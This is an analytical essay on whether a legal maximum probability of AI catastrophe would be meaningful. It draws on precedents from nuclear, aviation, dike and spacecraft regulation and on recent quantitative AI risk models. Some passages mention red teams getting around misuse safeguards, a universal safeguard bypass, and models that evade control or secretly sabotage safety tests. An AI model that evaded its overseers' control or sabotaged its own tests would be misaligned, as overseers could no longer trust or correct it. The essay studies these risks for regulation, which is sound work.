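Which accidents to count is open to dispute. Raju included two French accidents in which only a small part of the fuel melted. The industry's count, in the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, is three significant accidents in more than 20,000 reactor-years, or roughly 1 in 6,700. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts and also gets 1 in 1,900, but argues that today's risk is much lower because most of the ten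 happened in the industry's early years and many at experimental reactors. The estimates differ by a factor of more than three, even with several real accidents to count.

These figures cover the whole world, but the benchmark is for American reactors, which had only one of Raju's eight accidents, at Three Mile Island. Since then, American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years (100 reactors for 45 years). If the true rate of core melts were 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time would be about one in three. If the rate were five times as high, at 1 in 2,000, the chance of one or none would also be about one in three. The American record therefore can't show whether the country's reactors meet the benchmark.

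A much lower figure is easier to refute. Makers of newer reactors have claimed core-damage rates between about 1 in 1.4 million and 1 in 10 million. Raju, starting with no opinion about the true rate, calculated the probability that it is as low as these claims, given the accidents so far. The probability was at most about one in ten trillion if the accident rate was constant, and at most about one in five billion if safety improved as the industry gained experience.

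Raju's second calculation assumed that safety had improved by at most a factor of 50, whereas the makers claim rates at least 700 times lower than the historical average. His result is strong evidence against such a claim for the reactors that produced the record. It is less decisive for a new design, which a maker could say is a different machine, but a design with no record has only its maker's calculation to support it. Raju adds that the industry itself does not rely on these figures when it comes to accident liability.

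The NRC has still not set a numerical risk limit in its rules for new reactor designs. Its newest licensing route, Part 53, is optional and took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) reports that probability calculations are central to the rule, but applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the rule for having no single standard of what is safe enough. Critics fear a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers choose their own safety targets, but the NRC can reject an applicant's choice and has decades of reactor data to judge it by.

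### Airliners: one failure in a billion flight hours

American and European rules for large airliners require any failure that would prevent a safe landing to be "extremely improbable". Regulators interpret this in their guidance as about one in a billion per flight hour, and the European regulators explain how they got that number. Airliners had been having a serious accident about once in a million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. New designs were to do no worse, so the total probability of a serious accident from system failures could be at most one in ten million per flight hour. The regulators then assumed, by their own admission arbitrarily, that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failures, and divided this total equally among them.

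Aircraft manufacturers calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure rather than demonstrate it by flying, for the reasons Butler and Finelli worked out. Their engineers list what could go wrong and grade each failure by its effect. A "major" failure may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in ten million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. The engineers calculate the rates with fault trees, using component failure rates from earlier aircraft. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. Engineers don't assign software a failure probability. The industry's standard calls for more rigorous development and checking where a fault would do more harm, and states that this does not imply a failure rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks the assessment but delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's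 own employees.

Because the regulators started from an accident rate, the total risk can be observed even though the risk from each failure cannot. If the world's airliners flew 50 million hours a year and every one just met the limit for all hundred failures, they would have about five system-caused crashes a year. Crash records would therefore soon reveal a fleet that was much less safe than its certification implied.

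Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and the software relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and counter it within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, years before the aircraft entered service, and had described the result as catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. Two of the aircraft crashed within two years of the model entering service, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

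Boeing made its error before calculating any probabilities, when it graded the failure as "major". That grade exempted the failure from both the one-in-a-billion limit and the ban on single failures. A reviewer who checked the failure rates but accepted the grade would have found nothing wrong. Between the two crashes, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

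Airliners are nevertheless extremely safe, with far less than one fatal accident per million flights. In *Rational Accidents*, John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, accepts this record but denies that tests and calculations could have shown in advance that airliners would be this safe. He argues that fault trees help engineers think, but that the industry knows its aircraft are reliable because they have flown for a very long time and designers change them slowly. Investigators study every crash, manufacturers fix the faults identified, and the next model keeps most of what worked.

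Downer concludes that the same paperwork means much less for a technology that lacks this history. His main contrast is with nuclear reactors, which are few, differ in design, and seldom fail. Aviation also learned from hundreds of crashes, each small enough for the industry to survive. A regulator cannot plan to learn from reactor meltdowns or AI catastrophes in the same way. The 737 MAX fits his argument fairly well, since the fatal flaw was in a new function added to an airframe with decades of service.

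### Dutch dikes: the state supplies the model

The Netherlands comes closest to enforcing a probability. After the flood of 1953, which killed 1,836 people there, the government set the water levels that sea dikes had to withstand. For the most populous part of the coast, it chose a level expected once in 10,000 years. Since 2017 the law has instead limited the probability of flooding for each stretch of the main dikes. For almost all stretches, the limits run from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per year, depending on how many people and how much property lie behind them. Parliament wanted to ensure that, by 2050, everyone behind these dikes would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood.

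Changing the standard from a water level to a flooding probability meant that it also covered other ways a dike can fail. A dike that is high enough can still collapse when water seeps underneath and carries sand away, and a national study had found this danger to be larger than engineers had thought.

The regional water authorities, public bodies that maintain most of the dikes, assess each stretch at least every twelve years, and a national inspectorate supervises them. The state prescribes the method and supplies the statistics for water levels and waves, the formulas for each way a dike can fail, and the software. The authority adds measurements of its own dike, such as its height and the soil beneath it. An outsider with the same measurements should get about the same answer, so disputes about compliance are about the measurements, such as soil samples.

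Nobody knows whether the calculated flood probabilities are correct, because reliable records of Dutch storm surges cover little more than a century and a once-in-10,000-years level has to be extrapolated from them. The prescribed formulas can also omit a way that dikes fail. Assessors had been looking for problems at high water, but in 2003 a smaller canal dike at Wilnis, outside the national system, gave way in a drought because its peat had dried out and become too light to hold back the water.

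The law makes only agreement with the state's calculation verifiable. The state is therefore responsible for any error in the model, and the authorities are responsible for their measurements and repairs. The first round of assessments, which ended in the early 2020s, found that many stretches fell short, which led to a construction program lasting until 2050. This was easier to arrange with public bodies spending public money than it would be with competing companies, which would have a reason to fight an unfavorable result.

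### Spacecraft: multiplying unknown numbers

Scientists searching for life on other worlds don't want to find bacteria that spacecraft carried from Earth. In the 1960s the Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating Mars during the period of exploration. For Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean under its ice, the limit became 1 in 10,000 per mission.

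Mission teams used a formula associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman to show compliance. They estimated the number of microbes on board and multiplied it by the probabilities that a microbe would survive the journey, reach liquid water and grow there. The space agency's planetary protection staff reviewed the result. Technicians can count microbes on a spacecraft by swabbing it, and engineers can estimate the chance of a crash, but no one had data on whether an Earth microbe would grow in Europa's ocean.

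In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council advised against using this method for icy moons. It argued that multiplying unknown factors produces a number that looks more reliable than it is. If a formula has five such factors and each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 100,000 in either direction, which makes a limit of 1 in 10,000 meaningless. The committee instead proposed a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the spacecraft could reach a habitable region. If any answer ruled out contamination, the mission could skip the remaining questions.

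NASA nevertheless kept the 1 in 10,000 limit for Europa Clipper, which it launched in 2024. For Mars, international policy had already moved to limits on the number of bacterial spores a lander may carry, which technicians can count. In 2003 NASA avoided the calculation for Galileo, an old spacecraft, by steering it into Jupiter so that it could never hit Europa. There is almost no evidence from experience about whether the probabilities were right, because nobody has found contamination or been able to look for it properly.

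### When the number was useful, and whether frontier AI qualifies

The record of old systems is evidence about new ones only when designs are stable. Airliners meet this condition best, and dikes meet it too, but the Reactor Safety Study (1975) warned that its own figure would not carry over to later plants. Frontier AI meets the condition poorly, because developers release new models to gain abilities the old ones lacked. A regulator could require a developer to freeze a model for years, but users would keep finding new uses for it.

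Engineers also need data on smaller failures and a known path from these to the disaster. Pumps break, sand seeps under dikes, and sensors give false readings, often enough to count. AI also has plenty of small failures, such as models giving dangerous answers and users getting around safeguards, and developers could count them much more systematically than they do. The path is harder to establish, because nothing in AI corresponds to the fact that a large release from a reactor requires melted fuel. Analysts can list the steps that would have to succeed in a single scenario, such as a beginner making a dangerous virus with a model's help. But no one can list the scenarios themselves with comparable confidence, and one missing scenario could carry more risk than all the rest combined.

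A maximum probability also requires a hazard that doesn't adapt, but people who misuse AI do adapt. The NRC could leave sabotage out of its goals and deal with it through security rules, but an AI limit that left out deliberate misuse would not cover one of the main risks it is meant to address.

An authority can prescribe how the probability is calculated, as the Dutch state does. This is the one condition that a government could meet for AI simply by deciding to. It could publish a list of scenarios, a formula for each and the tests that supply the inputs, and two competent assessors would then get similar results for the same AI system. They would be checking only the developer's arithmetic under the government's assumptions, but that is more than checking an assertion. However, the Dutch formulas describe water and soil, which engineers have measured for generations. An AI formula written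 today would need the probability that an attacker succeeds with a model's help, or that a model evades its developer's control, and these are as uncertain as the growth of microbes on Europa.

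## How good are numerical estimates of AI risk?

Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate the inputs needed to calculate AI risk, such as the chance that an attacker succeeds with a model's help. They borrow their methods largely from nuclear engineering and mostly study cyberattacks and epidemics. Their estimates are useful for comparing options, such as a model with and without a safeguard, but are too uncertain to show that a developer meets a low limit on the probability of catastrophe.

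### Building a risk model

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. An invented example about ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) shows how it works.

Analysts first choose a scenario made up of a type of attacker, a type of target and a way of attacking. One example is criminal groups using ransomware against small companies. The analysts then split the expected yearly damage into four factors: the number of groups, the attempts each group makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They split the chance of success further into steps that must all work. For example, if attackers have a 50% chance of getting into the network, a 40% chance of then gaining administrator rights, a 50% chance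 of then spreading to other machines and a 40% chance of then locking the files, an attempt succeeds 4% of the time. If 100 groups each make 50 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected yearly damage is $40 million.

This figure is the baseline damage without AI, which analysts can estimate from crime reports and past cases. To estimate the effect of AI, they pick a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. If the experts expect 150 groups instead of 100, and a 75% chance of getting into the network instead of 50%, the yearly damage rises to $90 million. Nobody has data connecting benchmark scores to the success rate of real criminals, so analysts rely on the experts' judgment for that link. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates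 Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study, acknowledges that the first AI risk estimates must rely heavily on such judgment because many of the risks have no precedent.

The experts also give a range for each factor. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a random value from each range and multiplies the values, repeating this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the combined estimate is.

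### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. They used two benchmarks, one of 40 hacking-contest puzzles and one of 40 real software flaws. Of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached, nine took part, and these nine estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at five levels of difficulty, then discussed them in a workshop and revised them. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's later account of the project, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five invented experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

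AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder attackers, but the researchers also found a flaw in the procedure. The baseline ranges included a small chance of very high values, which raised the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetric ranges, which lowered the average, so an estimator can make AI look safer just by expressing less uncertainty.

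The researchers compared human and simulated experts on the scenario that both had estimated. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the overall increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts' results were so skewed that the average was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

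SaferAI has not yet compared its models with records of real attacks. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI system, that defenses do not improve, and that the factors are independent. A commenter on SaferAI's account objected that more criminals would join in if an attack paid well, and that victims would spend more on security as their losses grew. The commenter thought experts could take such reactions into account by estimating the total damage directly. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question may lead each of them to imagine a different scenario. The commenter answered that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree on the total, the model only hides their disagreement.

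The commenter has the better argument about the total, at least until SaferAI tests the two approaches against each other, as it hopes to do. But asking only for the total would not show defenders which step of an attack to block. In the small-company scenario, for example, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading through the network for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with the AI of late 2025.

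### Forecasts of epidemics and computer worms

For its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute directly asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the total chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With safeguards on companies' models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the median fell back to about 0.4%.

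Even ten years without such an epidemic would not show which figure is right, but some steps that could lead to one are easier to check. In 2025, a company called Active Site ran a randomized trial on whether language models help people with laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the results. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters did better than the specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of a large outbreak, and the estimates moved closer together. However, the forecasters had also seen each other's forecasts, which can produce agreement without improving accuracy. They thought the likelihood of an outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, but the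 trial did not test this link between laboratory skill and an outbreak.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses a simple model of attacks by lone individuals. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesize a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths per year. These figures imply an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so nearly every year would have no deaths, but a rare year could have more than a million. The chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold, not far from the fivefold increase in the institute's study. This agreement is modest evidence, since the two studies define the epidemic differently and both depend on expert opinion.

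GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a successor from July 2026, covers programs that spread from computer to computer and destroy data. John Halstead and Luca Righetti asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters what would happen if AI made "elite exploits" widely available, meaning attacks on common software that spread without anyone clicking on anything. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti call the uncertainty high and conclude that AI companies should test for this ability. That conclusion holds even if the damage estimate is several times too high, but a court could not use the estimate to decide whether a developer had exceeded a limit.

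### From the effort of evading safeguards to expected harm

A developer's safeguards affect how much help an attacker gets, and the developer can test them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to turn the test results into an estimate of harm. Their developer is hypothetical and their numbers are examples, so the paper doesn't estimate any real system's risk.

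Experts write a set of dangerous requests that a novice would need a model to answer. A red team tries to get the answers despite the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes, adding time for accounts it would have banned. Other experts estimate how many novices try to cause harm each year (a), the damage if one succeeds (D), how long novices are willing to spend, and the chance of success after a given time (p). The expected yearly harm is:

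R = a × D × (the average of p over the times that novices spend)

Safeguards reduce R by slowing people down. Suppose a novice needs answers to 100 requests and would make one a day without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes an extra day per request, the work takes 200 days, and a novice who gives up after 100 days has only half the answers. To find the harm the AI system adds, the developer subtracts the value of R without the system from its value with the system.

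Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden failure, in which someone discovers a way around the safeguards that works for any request. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a developer that promised to respond within one month would be in time. A one-month response would be too late for an attack that takes only a few days.

They call this a toy model and list six assumptions, "some of which are false", though they think a developer can choose versions that err toward overstating the risk. Another red team could repeat the safeguard test and compare its hours with the developer's, but nobody can repeat the estimates of a and D in the same way. The example safety case supports those estimates with "expert assessment".

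### What happens when five uncertain numbers are multiplied

Suppose a risk model multiplies five independent factors, and the experts' 90% range for each runs from a third of their best guess to three times it. The spacecraft example assumed the worst case, in which every error points the same way, but independent errors seldom do. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, and the spread of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The combined 90% range therefore runs from about a twelfth of the best guess to 12 times it (3^√5 ≈ 12), so the top is more than 100 times the bottom.

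Suppose the model's central estimate is a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the law's limit is 1 in 10,000. The limit lies within the model's range, which runs from about 1 in 230,000 to about 1 in 1,700. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the developer is over the limit is about one in three. The central estimate is within the limit, but the average over the whole distribution, about 1 in 6,600, exceeds it, so the developer and the regulator could agree on every input and still disagree about whether the developer had complied.

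A legislature could settle this by requiring the top of the range to be below the limit. The result would then depend on how confident the experts were, which would give developers a reason to hire confident ones. A developer with a central estimate of 1 in 50,000 would fail if its experts gave an uncertainty factor of 3 for each input, because the top of the range would be about 1 in 4,300. It would pass if they gave a factor of 2, because the top would then be about 1 in 10,600.

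It would also be hard to show that they were too confident. Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts in their ransomware study gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, as one might expect of people who know they disagree with their peers. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, and averaged 0.38. The factors also may not be independent. A model that is unexpectedly good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others too, which would make the true range wider than the calculated one.

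### Ratings in words

Developers usually describe risk in words instead of numerical ranges. In 2026, Anthropic used ratings such as "low" and "very low" for the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developer did not intend. These ratings appeared in its system cards, the reports it releases with new models.

It is hard to say what would show that a rating such as "very low" is wrong. A catastrophe would not be enough, because very unlikely events sometimes happen, and years without one would be as compatible with "moderate" as with "very low". Evidence that a model had secretly sabotaged its safety tests would undermine the reasons for the rating. But if "very low" has no definition, the developer decides whether that evidence raises the rating to "low", and nobody can show that the decision was wrong.

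People also understand such words differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Capability thresholds can have the same problem. SaferAI cites OpenAI's threshold for models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical threats. It argues that people can interpret such wording in different ways and that a company can easily revise it when it becomes inconvenient.

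Hickman's argument that numbers make disagreements clearer than words applies to these ratings too, and numbers can also be compared with events. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly records show no change, analysts know that something is wrong, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is much harder to refute. This check works for ransomware because victims lose money every year. A numerical estimate of catastrophic risk can still be compared with other people's estimates and with the legal limit. Clymer and colleagues begin by converting a developer's verbal risk levels into numbers, and any developer could do the same for "very low".

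### Comparing options and certifying a total

Risk models are most reliable for comparisons, because errors that affect both options cancel. In the formula from Clymer and colleagues, a and D are the same with and without safeguards, so overestimating the number of attempts tenfold doesn't change the estimated proportion of the model's risk that the safeguards remove. If a new safeguard changes only one factor in the five-factor example, the comparison's uncertainty is threefold instead of twelvefold. Comparisons can still go wrong when the estimators express their doubt differently for each option, as in SaferAI's two scenarios in which AI lowered the damage.

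The models also make assumptions visible. SaferAI had written down its assumption that defenders do nothing new, so critics could object to it. The models can also show which tests are worth running. In the ransomware scenario, the estimated damage depended much more on the benchmark of real software flaws than on the benchmark of contest puzzles.

Certifying total risk requires much more, because the errors no longer cancel and the analysts need to have covered every important scenario. SaferAI's nine scenarios do not add up to the total risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks, and its experts estimated average damage without a separate estimate for extreme attacks. For some catastrophes, there is also little experience to extrapolate from. A July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, covers catastrophic cyberattacks against the US power grid. Such an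 attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Murray and colleagues say their method does not apply to entirely new kinds of attack.

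## Would a legal maximum probability of AI catastrophe mean anything?

Nobody can certify a developer's total risk from estimates this uncertain, but some people still want the law to cap it. Probably the best-known is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if one in ten million per year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

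Other proposals tend to describe a cap without specifying its level. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, but they could define these by a model's capabilities instead of a probability. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, some researchers want a developer's safety case to show that the chance of catastrophe stays below an acceptable level while the model is in use.

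A legislature that looked to other industries for a number would find little agreement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites two limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people. A British limit for transporting dangerous substances treats one in a million per year as acceptable, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels requires one in 100 billion. The paper also cites a Dutch nuclear rule that allows a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident with ten deaths and divides that chance by 100 each time the death toll rises tenfold. Extended to a million deaths, the rule would allow a chance of one in a quadrillion per year, which is much stricter than Russell's figure for the death of everyone.

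### The case for and against a risk threshold

Koessler and colleagues at GovAI see several advantages in risk thresholds. A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, whereas a capability threshold may concern an ability that turns out to be harmless. It can also put cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale, such as expected deaths, so that a developer does not spend heavily on the smaller danger. They concede that risk estimates would achieve this without a limit, but a limit forces a company to act on its estimates. A limit set in advance also prevents the company from deciding, once it has a finished model to sell, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Risk thresholds still leave developers free to choose and improve their safeguards.

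Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. General-purpose models add a difficulty because the law must specify which of their many effects a developer is responsible for. Someone also has to decide how much a human life or the welfare of future generations is worth, though Koessler and colleagues note that companies already do this implicitly whenever they release a model.

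They also warn that a threshold gives companies a reason to estimate low. A company can use the uncertainty to get the result it wants, "with an added veneer of plausibility". Suppose an honest estimate, made by multiplying five factors, gives a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. If the company's analysts lower each factor by 30%, the result falls about sixfold, to 1 in 12,000, and the company passes. An outsider could hardly call any of the five lower figures unreasonable if the experts were unsure of each by a factor of three.

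Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate the probability of each step of an attack, which would make it harder for any of them to aim for a particular overall estimate. This helps only if the company does not choose the assessors, since it could pick optimists. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators may have to produce their own estimates to verify compliance. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

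That condition still does not hold. Researchers have since built risk models of the kind Koessler and colleagues wanted, but Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the models' exact numbers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, without guidance from regulators, such estimates may suggest a very broad plausible range instead of a clear cutoff. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that developers still rely on capability thresholds and apply them differently. Some would stop a release when a model crosses a threshold, while others would strengthen safeguards. Many leave out a safety margin for errors in their tests, although the EU's code of practice calls for one.

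According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), capability thresholds also tend to lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. One developer quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines its "risk thresholds" by how far a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a threat scenario, which makes them capability thresholds. A legislature that copied the term could wrongly believe it had capped a probability.

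### Four readings of the same cap

A statute might require a developer's AI systems to have "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe". This limit could mean four different things, and a regulator would check something different for each.

| What the cap limits | What a regulator would check | Would two competent assessors agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | The record of catastrophes | Yes, but every developer passes until the first one |
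| The output of a prescribed model | The developer's inputs and arithmetic | Mostly, about the calculated figure |
| An expert's degree of belief | Who gave the estimate and how | Often not |
| Nothing directly (a design target) | Whether the target shaped design decisions | Mostly about the process, not about the actual risk |

A limit on observed frequency is the only reading that concerns the real rate of catastrophes, and confirming compliance would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. But if a company caused one in its third year, a court could infer that it had probably broken the limit, though too late for the law to prevent the harm. A company within the limit would have had at most a 0.03% chance of causing a catastrophe by then.

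If the government prescribes the risk model, the verdict depends on the government's formula, as it does for the Dutch dikes. Before two assessors could agree, the government would have to settle several questions of scope that Koessler and colleagues raise, including the period over which harm counts. They suggest that twelve months might suit the business cycle but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. An assessor who counted only harm within a year of release could pass an AI model that another would fail on the same evidence. The government would also have to say whether harm abroad counts and how directly the AI model must have contributed. With those answers published, competent assessors should get similar figures, but a developer could pass under one edition of the formula and fail under the next without changing its AI model.

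If the cap refers to degrees of belief, whether it is met depends on whom the regulator asks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. Hubinger's figure is at least 1% a year, a hundred times the limit. The superforecasters' median of about 1 in 20,000 a year is within it. These forecasts cover all AI systems, so each developer would answer for only a share of the risk, but there is no agreed way to divide it.

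Russell has compared such forecasts with his own limit. In 2025 he said AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. In New Delhi in February 2026 he said the industry was off "by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He also mentioned engineers at AI companies who put the chance of catastrophe at 60% or 70%. The multiple depends on whose forecast he uses and whether he converts it into a yearly risk, as his limit requires.

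A law could reduce the disagreement by naming a panel and using its median estimate. The regulator could then check that the panel was properly chosen and had seen the evidence, but not whether each member reported an honest belief. Another equally qualified panel might reach a different verdict.

A design target works more like the NRC's safety goals. The regulator would check whether the developer had used the number to make decisions, such as adding a second safeguard because one could not plausibly keep the risk low enough. Two inspectors could agree on whether the developer had done this. The number would be useful, but the law would only require the developer to aim for it, not to meet it.

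### Adding up the limits

A cap on each developer's risk does not cap the total risk to society. If ten developers each operate at a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999^10, or about 1 in 1,000 per year. Over 50 years, it is about 5%. If the failures were linked, for instance because all ten relied on the same flawed safeguard, fewer years would have a catastrophe, but several could happen in the same year. The average would still be one catastrophe per 1,000 years.

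A legislature could instead set a limit for society and divide it, as aviation regulators did with their total for system failures. If ten developers equally shared a limit of 1 in 10,000, each would be held to 1 in 100,000, which is ten times harder to demonstrate. To make room for an eleventh developer, the regulator would have to reduce the others' shares or have kept some of the total in reserve.

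Limits also add up within one company. Separate limits of 1 in 10,000 for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would allow a total of about 1 in 3,300. Koessler and colleagues report that American regulators of commercial rocket launches replaced separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. This was easy because the old limits all covered the same kind of harm. AI developers judge their risks one at a time, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats combining them as unsolved, partly because financial losses, deaths and violations of rights have no common unit.

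Total risk can grow unnoticed if the law counts only marginal risk, the risk that each developer adds. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models that together add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, so each company could truthfully report that its own model adds almost nothing. The usual legal test of causation, whether the harm would have happened without the model, would clear all ten. Koessler and colleagues fear that a baseline that includes competitors' future systems would let each company behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A regulator could instead compare each model with a world without AI, but would then count the same attack against all ten companies.

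### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

In each of these problems, uncertainty benefits the developer if the regulator has to prove a violation. Russell would put the burden of proof on the developer instead. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, an interview from September 2026, he describes a "barrier across the track" that a developer may cross only after demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties. He says aeroplanes and medicines are already regulated this way.

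Under this defense of a cap, the regulator need not accept the developer's claim, even if nobody can measure the risk and the only figure is the developer's own. A developer that cannot show the risk is low may not take it. The developer, which profits from the model and knows it best, then has to reduce the uncertainty. It also has a reason to look for designs whose safety it can demonstrate, which an unconditional ban would not give it.

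Critics can reply that this limit amounts to a ban. Russell's one in 100 million is about 5,000 times stricter than even the superforecasters' median for AI as a whole. In the earlier example, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument alone raised the total risk to one in 100,000, a thousand times Russell's limit. Every frontier model would then fail, including any that are safe, and would also fail a limit of one in a million. Russell calls the training of language models on vast amounts of text "intrinsically unsafe", so he may well regard this as the right outcome. But a legislature that wants this outcome could pass a moratorium instead, so that voters would understand what it had decided.

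Russell's examples support the burden of proof better than they support the cap. A drug maker has to show that its product is safe enough to sell. But if 3,000 patients take the drug in a trial and none dies from it, then by the rule of three, the death rate is only known to be below about 1 in 1,000. Drug regulators accept evidence of that strength because they weigh it against the drug's benefits and keep monitoring its safety after it goes on sale. Aircraft makers do have to meet a numerical limit, but they have decades of experience with similar aircraft to use as evidence.

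The critics' reply is not always right, however, because much depends on the standard of proof. The developer in the five-factor example had a central estimate of 1 in 20,000 and about a one-in-three chance of exceeding the limit of 1 in 10,000. It passes if the law requires it to show that it is probably within the limit, but fails if the law requires 95% confidence, which would take a central estimate below about 1 in 120,000. With a fairly loose limit and a modest standard of proof, the number would matter because some models would pass and others would not. As the limit or the standard becomes stricter, the cap approaches a ban on frontier models.

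Developers also lack access to some of the evidence. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points. A developer could lose its case because it lacks information that the government keeps secret. A fair rule would therefore need the government to supply some of the evidence.

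### Using the cap to set other limits

Koessler and colleagues prefer to use a risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds. If a legislature did the same and never made the risk threshold the test of compliance, no developer would have to prove how likely its AI was to cause a catastrophe.

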